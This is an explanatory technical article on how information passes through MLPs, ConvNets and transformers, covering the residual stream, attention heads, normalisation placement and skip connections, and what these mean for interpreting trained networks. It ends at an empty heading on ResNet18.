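# How information flows through transformers, MLPs and ConvNets, and what this means for interpreting them

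## How does information pass through an MLP or a ConvNet?

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. The neurons are arranged in layers, which run in a fixed order from the input (such as an image or a piece of text) to the output. In a sequential network, such as a multilayer perceptron (MLP) or a plain convolutional network (ConvNet), each layer takes its input only from the layer just before it. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, each layer instead adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, which every later layer can read. This difference matters a good deal for interpreting trained networks.

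### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and then adds another number called the bias. It applies an activation function to the total, and the result is the neuron's activation. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write this as σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, b the bias and σ the activation function.

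One of the most common activation functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1 turns inputs of 3 and 4 into 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, and outputs 3. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, so it outputs 0. This bend at zero makes depth useful, because without it each output of a stack of layers would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, however many layers there were.

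A training procedure sets the weights by starting from arbitrary values, comparing the network's outputs with the right answers over many examples, and adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. So the developers know every weight in the finished network, but in almost all cases they do not know how it does what it does. As a practical test of understanding, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that someone who knows the network's mechanisms should be able to predict its behaviour, or control or improve it. The paper describes the work as taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and then checking the proposal. This can reveal odd mechanisms, such as the Fourier transform that one small transformer learned to use for modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). Researchers recognised that strategy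 only in retrospect.

To analyze a network in parts, we need some idea of where each part begins and ends, and of which parts can affect which others. The network's architecture determines which parts can affect which others before training starts.

### The MLP, one layer at a time

A layer of an MLP is a set of neurons that all take the same list of inputs. With the weights of the whole layer in one matrix W_l (one row per neuron) and the biases in a vector b_l, the layer computes

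h_l = ReLU(W_l h_(l-1) + b_l)

where h_(l-1) is the list of activations from the layer before and h_0 is the input x. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU, so that its outputs can be negative.

If f1, f2 and f3 are three such layers, the whole network is f3(f2(f1(x))). *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) uses this notation for a plain feed-forward network. The layer f3 receives only the output of f2, not x or f1(x). If two different inputs produce the same activations at layer 2, every later layer therefore produces the same output for both, whatever its weights.

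The ReLU makes such collisions easy. A neuron outputs 0 whether its total is −3 or −5, so the difference is lost unless another neuron in the same layer preserves it.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, put this in the terms of information theory. Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let Y be the correct label for an input X and Ŷ the label that the network predicts. Because each layer processes only the output of the previous one, the layers form a Markov chain, and for any layer j that comes before a layer i,

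I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h_j) ≥ I(Y; h_i) ≥ I(Y; Ŷ)

Information about the label can stay level from layer to layer or fall. It cannot rise.

Some loss of information is desirable, because most of the detail in a photograph has no bearing on whether it shows a dog. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (Armano, 2025) therefore separately measures the irrelevant information that a layer fails to remove and the relevant information that is missing from its output. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Researchers disagree about whether training proceeds by compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that an MLP first fits its data and then compresses its representation of the input. Armano lists later researchers' objections that ReLU networks may show no compression phase at all, and that the phase may be an artefact of how people estimate mutual information. The inequality above holds either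 way, because it follows from how the layers are connected, but it sets only an upper limit and can't be used to work out how much information a particular network loses.

### Convolution

An MLP can take an image as input, but it uses weights inefficiently. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers (three per pixel, for red, green and blue), and every neuron in the first layer would need a separate weight for each of them. A detector for vertical edges in the top left corner would share no weights with one for vertical edges in the middle.

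A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, over the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and a bias, and applies the ReLU. For example, a 3×3 kernel with a bias of 0 and three rows of (−1, 0, 1) detects vertical edges anywhere in a greyscale image where dark on the left changes to bright on the right. If black is 0 and white is 1, a patch at such an edge with three rows of (0, 0, 1) gives a total of 3. On a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the total is 0. At an edge from bright to dark, with three rows of (1, 1, 0), the total is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0.

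The grid of outputs from one kernel is called a channel. A layer has many kernels, so it produces many channels, each a map of where its kernel responded. Each kernel in the next layer spans all of these channels, so a 3×3 kernel over 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. Because its kernels combine information across channels, a later layer can combine edges into corners, and layers further on can detect curves and other more complex patterns.

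A convolutional layer is still an MLP layer, with two restrictions that Petersen and Zech call sparsity and weight sharing. Most entries of the weight matrix stay at zero, because each neuron connects only to the patch beneath it, and the remaining entries repeat from one position to the next. A first layer of 64 kernels, each 3×3 in size, needs 1,728 weights on a colour image, whereas a layer without the restrictions would need about 483 billion to connect the same 150,528 inputs to the same 3.2 million outputs. Everything in the last section about what later layers can and cannot recover also applies to ConvNets.

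### How far a neuron's inputs reach

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. With 3×3 kernels that move one pixel at a time (a stride of 1), the field is 3 pixels across after one layer. A neuron in the second layer reads a 3×3 patch of first-layer outputs, whose own patches overlap, so its field is 5 pixels across. Each further layer adds one pixel on every side, so the field is 2n + 1 pixels across after n layers. At that rate, a network would need 112 layers for a single neuron's field to span an image 224 pixels wide.

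Designers speed this up by having some layers shrink the grid. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives the general rule for a network with a single path. The receptive field starts at one pixel wide, and each layer widens it by the kernel width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. Once a layer has halved the grid's width and height, a step of one position covers two of the original pixels, so every later 3×3 layer widens the field by 4 pixels instead of 2.

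A neuron's receptive field contains all the pixels that can influence it, but some influence it more than others. In one dimension, three layers of width 3 give a receptive field of 7 pixels. The numbers of paths from these pixels to the final neuron are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1, so the centre pixel has seven times as many as either end pixel. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of pixels follows a bell curve and that those with non-negligible influence fill only a fraction of the receptive field.

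The designer sets all of these distances by choosing kernel sizes and strides before training. The neuron at row 50, column 80 of a 3×3 layer draws on rows 49 to 51 and columns 79 to 81, with the same weights, whatever the image shows. If relevant evidence lies in a far corner, that neuron doesn't receive it, and the information has to move inwards by fixed steps through the layers that follow. Max-pooling, a common way to shrink the grid, is a partial exception. It keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the image determines which position's value is kept, but the windows are fixed. A transformer's attention heads, by contrast, compute the weights between positions afresh for every input.

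### VGG and InceptionV1

VGG, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), is a clear example of a sequential ConvNet. Its best-known versions have 16 and 19 layers with weights. The network mostly repeats a 3×3 convolution with stride 1, followed by a ReLU. Five max-pooling layers each halve the grid's width and height, taking it from 224 positions across to 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. Three ordinary MLP layers then output one score for each of 1,000 kinds of object.

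In the 16-layer version, the convolutions add 180 pixels to the receptive field and the pooling layers add 31. Together with the starting pixel, that makes the 212 pixels that Araujo and colleagues report. After these layers, the image has become a block of 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers, which the first MLP layer reduces to 4,096 activations. The last two layers get all their information about the image from those activations.

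Simonyan and Zisserman chose small kernels because three stacked 3×3 layers cover the same 7×7 window as one 7×7 layer with roughly half the weights (27C² against 49C², for C channels in and out). The three layers also apply the ReLU three times instead of once. When they replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in one of their networks with a single 5×5 layer, the error rate was 7% higher.

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, dates from the same year and has a more complicated layout. Much of the early work on interpreting single neurons used it. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built most of it from nine blocks. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes each block as having four parallel branches: a 1×1 convolution, a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3, a 1×1 convolution followed by a 5×5, and a pooling step followed by a 1×1 convolution. The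 block then concatenates the results, placing their channels side by side without adding them. The first block takes in 192 channels and puts out 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256.

InceptionV1 has parallel branches but no skip connections. A skip connection carries a block's input around the block and adds it to the block's output. In InceptionV1, every branch, including the short one, puts its input through weights and a ReLU, and the next block receives only the concatenated result, so InceptionV1 is as sequential from one block to the next as VGG. Parallel branches are easy to confuse with skip connections, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) even calls the short branch of an Inception block a shortcut.

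### The cost of carrying a number forward

Suppose that an early layer has computed something that only a much later layer needs. In a sequential network every layer in between has to pass it on, and the ReLU gets in the way. A single neuron with a weight of 1 and no bias copies 3 correctly but turns −3 into 0. The solution is to use two neurons, one with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of −1, because for any number x

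x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

With x = −3, the first neuron outputs ReLU(−3) = 0 and the second outputs ReLU(3) = 3. A later layer can recover x by weighting these outputs by 1 and −1, which gives 0 − 3 = −3. Each additional layer the number passes through needs its own two neurons to hold the 0 and the 3. Each of these neurons has a weight of 1 from the matching neuron in the previous layer and weights of 0 from all the others.

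Petersen and Zech prove that, in general, a ReLU network can pass d numbers unchanged through L hidden layers if each layer has 2d neurons, using 2d(L + 1) non-zero weights in total. Passing 100 numbers through 10 layers this way takes 200 neurons per layer and 2,200 weights. Mathematicians who construct networks by hand routinely add these extra neurons and weights. For example, *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) uses the same identity to make a shallow network as deep as another, so that the two can run side by side.

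A number that is never negative, such as the output of an earlier ReLU, needs only one neuron per layer to carry it forward. So does a number with a known lower limit. If x never falls below −10, a neuron can compute ReLU(x + 10) and the next layer can subtract the 10. But the value still occupies a neuron in every layer it passes through, and that neuron can't be used for anything else.

Trained networks appear to do this sort of doubling in their first layers. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (Shang, Sohn and colleagues, 2016) examined AlexNet, a sequential ConvNet from 2012, and matched each kernel with the one that pointed most nearly in the opposite direction. In the first layer, the paired kernels were much closer to exact opposites than random kernels would be. The paper suggests that the network needs both signs of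 each response, but ReLU lets only one through. The researchers then tested an activation function that outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a network with this function, half as many kernels and half the weights had an average error of 9.44%, compared with 10.20% for the original ReLU version. The pairing faded in AlexNet's deeper layers, so this is evidence that early layers preserve both signs, but not that sequential networks carry values intact through many layers.

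There is some evidence that plain ConvNet layers are bad at copying their input. Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain ConvNets of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by using the same 18 layers and having the other 16 copy their input. Instead, its error was higher, at 28.54% against 27.94%. It also did worse on the training images, which rules out overfitting. The researchers suspected that stacks of nonlinear layers have trouble learning to copy their input, though they did not settle the question. Their remedy was to add the input back in after every few layers.

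## What does a transformer do differently?

A transformer adds the input back in around every layer, whereas He and colleagues did so after every few layers. In most current transformers, the sum then passes to the next layer unchanged. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. That version had an encoder, which processed the sentence to be translated, and a decoder, which produced the translation one piece at a time. Most of today's language models are decoder-only, meaning they drop the encoder and use the decoder to continue a text.

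### One token's path through the network

A good model should continue the text "keep the wolves at" with "bay". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, we treat each word as one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. These vectors had 512 numbers in the 2017 transformer, and in large models they can have tens of thousands. The model also needs information about word order. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each embedding to mark its position, while many later models build the position into the attention calculation instead.

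There are now four vectors, one per position, and each is the start of a residual stream. The stream at "at" matters most because the model will predict the next word from it. The first attention layer computes a vector from the streams at "at" and the three earlier positions, and adds it to the stream at "at". This vector might carry the information that "keep" occurred earlier. The first MLP layer then computes another vector from the updated stream at "at" alone and adds that too. Together, these two layers make up one block, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 96 blocks. The other three streams go through the same steps with the same weights.

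A causal mask sets the attention weights on later positions to zero, so no position can read from a later one. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and without the mask it could copy that token from the next position.

After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector at the "at" position into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

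A transformer with no blocks, only an embedding and an unembedding, would still be a crude language model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that such a model can learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Larger transformers still contain this direct path from embedding to unembedding, since the embedding stays in the residual stream to the end.

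### The stream is a sum

To see why it stays there, number the attention and MLP layers in one sequence, so that layer 1 is the first attention layer, layer 2 the first MLP layer, and so on. Let x_0 be the embedding, including any position vector, and let f_k be the function that layer k computes. Leaving normalisation aside for now, every layer does the same thing with its output:

x_k = x_(k-1) + f_k(x_(k-1))

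Here x_k stands for the streams at all positions, because an attention layer reads several of them, but the addition happens at each position separately. Substituting each line into the next gives

x_1 = x_0 + f_1(x_0)

x_2 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1)

x_3 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + f_3(x_2)

and in general

x_k = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + … + f_k(x_(k-1))

Layer k + 1 reads x_k, so its input is the embedding plus the outputs of all k layers before it. The last MLP layer of GPT-3 reads the sum of the embedding and 191 earlier outputs. In a sequential network, it would read only the output of the layer just before it.

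The formula is older than the transformer. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) derived it for ConvNets with skip connections and contrasted it with the formula for a plain network. Ignoring the activation functions, a plain network's output is the input multiplied by one weight matrix after another. Elhage and colleagues made the skip-connection formula the starting point for analysing transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues still use it that way in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

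Later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones. The output f_3(x_2) depends on x_2, which contains f_1(x_0) and f_2(x_1), so if layer 1 had written something else, layers 2 and 3 would probably have done so too. The formula separates the contents of the stream after the layers have run, but it doesn't show what would happen if we removed one term.

### Reading, writing and the MLP layers inside a transformer

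A layer reads from the stream by multiplying the stream by a weight matrix. It writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. Suppose the stream has three dimensions. The embedding is (2, 0, 1) and the first attention layer has added (0, 3, 0), so the stream is (2, 3, 1). A neuron in the MLP layer with input weights (1, 1, 0) and no bias reads 2 + 3 = 5, of which 2 came from the embedding and 3 from the attention layer. The ReLU leaves the 5 unchanged. If the neuron's output weights are (0, 0, 0.2), it writes (0, 0, 1), and the stream becomes (2, 3, 2). In a sequential network, the next layer would have received only (0, 0, 1).

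Each layer reads from the stream by taking a weighted sum, so what it reads splits exactly into contributions from each earlier component, as the 5 does here. Multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights therefore measures the direct link between them, however far apart they are. Researchers call these products virtual weights. Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change what the model does.

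Every transformer block contains an MLP layer, and these layers together hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard model. In the 2017 version, each attention layer has four matrices of 512 by 512, or about 1 million weights. Each MLP layer has one matrix that takes the 512 numbers up to 2,048 neurons and another that takes them back down to 512, for a total of about 2 million weights. The name "MLP layer" can be misleading, because only the inside of the layer works like a sequential network. There, the second matrix receives only the 2,048 activations, which no longer contain whatever the ReLU has set to zero. But the layer's result is then added to the stream it was computed from, so a neuron that discards a value doesn't remove that value from the stream.

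Barez and colleagues list several ways that layers in newer models differ. For example, groups of heads share some weights in Llama 3's attention layers, and DeepSeek-V3's MLP layers contain many small MLPs but use only some of them for each token. The sum formula still holds for these variants because f_k can be any function.

### Heads in the same layer add up

An attention layer consists of several heads, eight in the 2017 transformer. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying the resulting vector by an output matrix, W_O. Elhage and colleagues show that this calculation is a sum with one term per head, although the concatenation makes it look as though the matrix mixes the heads together.

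Suppose that there are two heads, with results of one number each, 3 and 4, and that the stream has three dimensions. The output matrix then has three rows and two columns. Let its columns be (1, 0, 5) and (2, −1, 0). Multiplying the matrix by the concatenated vector (3, 4) gives (11, −4, 15). But the first column only ever multiplies the first head's result, and the second column the second head's. So one can give each head its own column and add up afterwards:

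3 × (1, 0, 5) + 4 × (2, −1, 0) = (3, 0, 15) + (8, −4, 0) = (11, −4, 15)

With real heads, each result has 64 numbers instead of one, and the 512-by-512 output matrix splits into eight blocks of 64 columns. Each head uses its own block to write to the stream. Implementations concatenate the results only because it is faster on the hardware.

All heads in a layer read the same stream, and none receives another's output until the layer is finished. They run independently in this sense, so one can study what a single head wrote without running the others. But training shapes them together. Elhage and colleagues mention that a head may ignore a token because another head in the same layer handles it, so one head's weights can mislead a reader about what the whole layer does.

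The outputs of the neurons in an MLP layer also add up in this way. Each neuron adds its activation multiplied by its own column of the output matrix, so the sum formula can have a separate term for each head and each neuron.

### How information moves between positions

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. In each head, one set of weights determines which positions it reads from, and a separate set determines what it copies from them.

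To choose where to read, the head turns the stream at the reading position into a short vector called the query, and the stream at every position it may read from into a vector called the key. For reading position i and source position j, it computes the score

(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

where W_Q and W_K are weight matrices, x_i and x_j are the streams at the two positions and d is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the 2017 model. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that are positive and add up to 1. If the head at "at" gives "keep" a score of 3 and the other three positions (including "at" itself) a score of 0, "keep" gets a weight of 0.87 and the others about 0.04 each.

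The head multiplies the stream at each source position by a value matrix W_V and averages the results using the attention weights. It then multiplies the average by its own block of W_O and adds the result to the stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues call W_Q and W_K the head's query-key part, and W_O and W_V its output-value part. The value matrix reduces 512 numbers to 64, so one head can copy only a small part of what a stream contains.

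The effects of keeping the two parts separate are visible in a small model. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, and found heads that had learned phrases such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The query-key part makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the output-value part then raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". But apart from its strength, what a head copies from "keep" is the same whichever word attends to it. A head that raises the probability of these two phrases must therefore also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", as the researchers found. They could predict this mistake from the weights, which is a fairly demanding test of understanding, although models with more layers have other ways to correct it.

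These heads do a lot of copying, where attending to a token makes the model more likely to produce that token again. In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy significantly. The researchers judged this from the eigenvalues of the heads' matrices, which they consider strong evidence but not proof.

A convolution also combines information from several positions, but their offsets are fixed. A layer with a kernel of width 3 is loosely like three heads whose attention weights never change: one always reads the position to the left, one the position itself and one the position to the right. The likeness is only loose because a kernel can use all the channels, while a head is limited to 64 dimensions. In a transformer, the same head may read from the previous word in one sentence and from a word 500 positions back in the next.

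This also changes how far information can travel in one step. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and a convolution of width 3 covers each position and the two before it. Information from the first token would need 500 layers to reach the last one, or 7 if each successive layer spaced its kernel more widely. Attention needs only one layer, but each position has to compute a score for every earlier one, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues point out that averaging over positions blurs detail, which is one reason for having several heads.

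To separate choosing where to read from copying the information found there, Elhage and colleagues run a model twice. They record all the attention weights in the first run and force the model to reuse them in the second. For a model without MLP layers, and ignoring normalisation, each logit in the second run is a weighted sum of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear step was computing the attention weights.

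### Where the normalisation goes

The sum formula left out one operation, normalisation, which transformers use regularly to keep the numbers in their vectors from becoming too large or too small for stable training. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean from each number, divides by the standard deviation, and then multiplies each result by a learned factor. Without the learned factors, (2, 3, 1) and (4, 6, 2) both become about (0, 1.22, −1.22), because normalisation removes the overall size of the vector. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction.

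There are two main places to put this step:

post-norm: x_k = LN(x_(k-1) + f_k(x_(k-1)))

pre-norm: x_k = x_(k-1) + f_k(LN(x_(k-1)))

Vaswani and colleagues used post-norm, which normalises the stream itself after every addition. Pre-norm normalises only the copy that each layer reads, so the stream itself isn't normalised until the end, just before the unembedding.

Only pre-norm leaves the sum intact. With post-norm, each normalisation rescales everything written so far. If a layer's output is about as large as the stream and at right angles to it, their sum is √2 times as long as either, and normalising shrinks both by that factor. After the 12 layers of the 2017 encoder (six attention layers and six MLP layers), the embedding would shrink to 1/64 of its original size. One can still write the result as a weighted sum, but each weight depends on the input and on every later layer.

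The streams (2, 3, 1) and (4, 6, 2) show the difference. In a post-norm model, normalisation makes them identical except for the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so later layers receive nearly the same input for both. In a pre-norm model, the next layer also receives nearly identical normalised copies, but the streams themselves still differ. If that layer adds (0, 0, 1) to each, they become (2, 3, 2) and (4, 6, 3), which point in different directions, so the following layer receives different inputs even after normalisation.

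Model developers switched to pre-norm because deep post-norm models are hard to train, not to make models easier to interpret. Researchers explain the difficulty in different ways. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) attributes it to exploding gradients (gradients are the signals used to adjust each weight during training). Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, calculate that the gradient along the skip connections shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer as it travels back through the network, so the early layers hardly learn. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared the two designs in models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with 128 to 512 combinations of training settings for each, and found post-norm harder to tune at every size. Pre-norm has become the default, and both GPT-3 and Llama use it.

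A drawback of pre-norm is that nothing limits the size of the stream, which, as *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) notes, tends to grow with depth. Suppose an early layer writes a value of 2 into a stream of length 10, and later outputs bring the length to 20 without changing that value. Layers normalise the stream before reading it, so they now read the value at half its former strength. To account for this, Elhage and colleagues fold the fixed parts of the normalisation into the neighbouring weights, which leaves a single scaling factor per position. This factor is constant for a given input, so the split into contributions remains exact, but it varies between inputs.

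Some models also normalise each layer's output just before adding it to the stream. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) names Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as examples. The stream is still a plain sum, because the normalisation applies only to the new term. Other researchers are trying to make post-norm work. Chen and Wei multiply the stream by the total number of layers before each addition, and have trained networks of more than 1,000 layers this way. *KiteNorm* (2026) is a more recent attempt. If one of these designs caught on, the stream would no longer be a plain sum in new models.

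### What later layers can recover

It is tempting to say that a sequential network loses information and a transformer doesn't. The relevant theorem is the data processing inequality. If C depends on A only through B, then

I(A; B) ≥ I(A; C)

where I is mutual information, as before. In other words, processing B can't add anything about A that B doesn't already contain. The chain of inequalities for MLPs and ConvNets is this theorem applied once per layer.

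In a transformer too, the streams at all positions after layer 10 are a function of the streams at all positions after layer 9. So if two texts produce exactly the same streams after layer 9, their streams will also be the same after every later layer. Skip connections don't change this.

However, B has to be the whole state of the network, and in a transformer it is easy to pick only part of it by mistake. The stream at a single position can gain information that was already in the state at another position, as the stream at "at" does when a head copies something from "keep". A single layer's output isn't the whole state either, although it is in a sequential network. Layer 10 reads the entire stream, not just what layer 9 added, so it may write something about "keep" even if layer 9's output contained nothing about it.

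The dispute over compression in MLPs began when Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tried to measure how much information real networks lose. They trained small MLPs, with at most seven hidden layers of 2 to 12 neurons, on 4,096 possible inputs. They sorted each neuron's activation into one of 30 intervals and calculated how much information each layer contained about the input and about the label. They believed that the compression they measured helps networks generalise.

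Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the code and traced the compression to the activation function. The original networks used tanh rather than ReLU, and tanh flattens out near −1 and 1. As the weights grow, most activations end up close to these two values and therefore in the same two intervals, so the measured information falls even though the activations still differ slightly. They add that for continuous inputs and a network without noise, the true mutual information is generally infinite, so any finite figure depends on the chosen intervals. Later work didn't settle the matter. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) cites a review in which six studies found a compression phase, six found none and nine had mixed results. These measurements are of little use for comparing architectures.

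Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a decoder-only transformer with smooth activation functions, two different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors at the last position. "Almost surely" means that random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of producing weights for which this fails. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. So, strictly speaking, these models lose no information about the prompt at any layer, and the inequality holds with equality throughout.

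Later layers may still be unable to use all of this information. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt from the vectors at all positions of one layer, token by token, by trying candidates from the vocabulary until one gives a matching vector. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up, likewise treats the amount of computation needed as the real difficulty. A transformer layer can't run this kind of search. It reads its input through a single multiplication by a weight matrix, so information that is present but scrambled is of little use to it.

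In practice, it therefore matters whether information stays in a form that a later layer can easily read. A transformer keeps it in that form by default, while a sequential network needs particular weights to do so. If all of a layer's weights and biases are zero, a layer in a sequential network outputs zeros and everything before it is lost, whereas a layer in a transformer adds zero to the stream and leaves it unchanged. To carry −3 through ten ReLU layers, a sequential network needs two neurons in each layer, with the right weights. A transformer needs no neurons for this, as long as no layer writes anything else in the same direction.

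That condition can be hard to meet. If a one-dimensional stream contains 1 and a layer adds 3, the result is 4, the same as if the stream contained 2 and the layer added 2. Later layers can't tell these cases apart unless another dimension records the difference. Space in the stream is also scarce, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that in the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and all of them write to that stream. They also found hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading a value and writing its negative.

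## Do ConvNets with skip connections work like transformers?

ConvNets with skip connections work only partly like transformers. In both, each block adds its output to a running sum. But in ResNet, the ConvNet that made skip connections popular, a ReLU acts on the sum after every addition, and the sum changes width several times. Later ConvNets removed the ReLU but kept the changes of width. Standard ConvNets also have no equivalent of attention, so they combine positions with the same weights for every image.

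### From memory cells to residual blocks

The idea of carrying a value forward by addition comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and use the same weights at each step. In 1991, Sepp Hochreiter analysed why these networks were so hard to train on long sequences. The gradient has to travel back through all the steps, and if each step halves it, less than a millionth is left after 20 steps. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's long short-term memory network (LSTM), from 1997, avoids this with memory cells. At each step, the network adds something to a cell's old value:

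c_t = c_(t-1) + new content

The old value enters the sum with a weight of 1, so the gradient doesn't shrink as it flows back through the cell. A version from 2000 added a forget gate, which multiplies the old value by a number between 0 and 1 so the network can clear a cell.

In May 2015, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber applied the same idea to layers instead of time steps. A layer in their highway network computes

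y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

where H(x) is the output of an ordinary layer and T(x) is a gate with a value between 0 and 1. If x is 5, H(x) is 2 and the gate is at 0.1, the layer outputs 0.2 + 4.5 = 4.7, so most of the old value survives. Highway networks with 50 and 100 layers had a lower training error than plain networks of the same depth, but they did no better than a highway network with 20 layers.

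Kaiming He and colleagues published ResNet in December of that year. It has no gates. Each block computes a function F(x), usually with two or three convolutions, and adds it to x. With skip connections, the 34-layer network finally did better than the 18-layer one, with an error of 25.03% against 27.88%. ResNet won the 2015 ImageNet competition. Some networks from the 1960s and 1980s already had connections that skipped layers, but those connections had their own weights, so they didn't pass their input on unchanged.

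Vaswani and colleagues adopted skip connections for the transformer in 2017. In 2016, He and colleagues had moved ResNet's ReLU and normalisation inside the block, ahead of the convolutions, so that nothing modified the sum of the block's input and output. With this pre-activation design, they trained networks of more than 1,000 layers. Transformers went through the same revision, and the pre-norm version normalises inside the block, before the attention or MLP layer.

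### Three properties of the residual stream

People often use the term "residual stream" for both transformers and ConvNets with skip connections, but a transformer combines three properties that don't always occur together. Each layer adds its output to the stream instead of replacing it. The stream keeps the same width throughout, and no nonlinear function acts on the stream itself. The network also computes from the input how much each position should take from the others.

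The ReLU after each addition in the original ResNet can stop a channel's final value from being a simple sum of the blocks' contributions and its starting value. Suppose a channel starts at 3, one block adds −5 and the next adds 4. In a transformer's stream, the result would be 3 − 5 + 4 = 2. In the original ResNet, the ReLU turns the −2 after the first addition into 0, so the channel ends up at 4. If the sums stay positive for a given image, the ReLU doesn't change them, and the final value can still be split into contributions by simple addition.

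Changing the width does less harm. When a ConvNet shrinks its grid and adds channels, the sum passes through a convolution. Convolutions compute weighted sums, so the result still splits into one part for each earlier block. But each feature now lies in a new direction, and some spatial detail is lost.

| Network | Adds outputs to a running sum? | One width, and nothing nonlinear on the sum? | Computes mixing weights from the input? |
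|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | No | No running sum | No |
| VGG | No | No running sum | No |
| Original ResNet | Yes | No: a ReLU after each addition, and several widths | No |
| Pre-activation ResNet | Yes | Partly: no ReLU after the additions, but several widths | No |
| ConvNeXt | Yes | Partly: no ReLU after the additions, but several widths | No |
| MLP-Mixer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pre-norm transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

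The last column leaves aside max-pooling, which VGG uses five times and ResNet once, near the start.

ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a ConvNet whose design borrows heavily from vision transformers. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes a block that begins with a convolution, often 7×7, applied to each channel separately. Layer normalisation follows, then two 1×1 convolutions with a smooth variant of the ReLU between them, and the block adds the result to its input. The 1×1 convolutions work on one position at a time, widening the vector and then narrowing it, as a transformer's MLP layer does. The large convolution takes the place of attention. But the "Tiny" version has four stages of 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks, and the width doubles from each stage to the next, from 96 channels to 768, so at most nine consecutive blocks add to a sum of the same width.

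MLP-Mixer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2021, has a stream like a transformer's but no attention. It cuts an image into patches and alternates between two kinds of MLP, one that combines positions and one that works on each position separately, with a skip connection around each. It can move information across the whole image in one step, but the weights between any two positions stay fixed after training.

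The 2017 transformer doesn't fully meet these criteria either, because it normalises the stream after each addition, the same point where the original ResNet applies its ReLU. The effects differ, because normalisation rescales the whole vector while a ReLU sets individual negative values to zero.

### Skipping and overwriting in ResNet18

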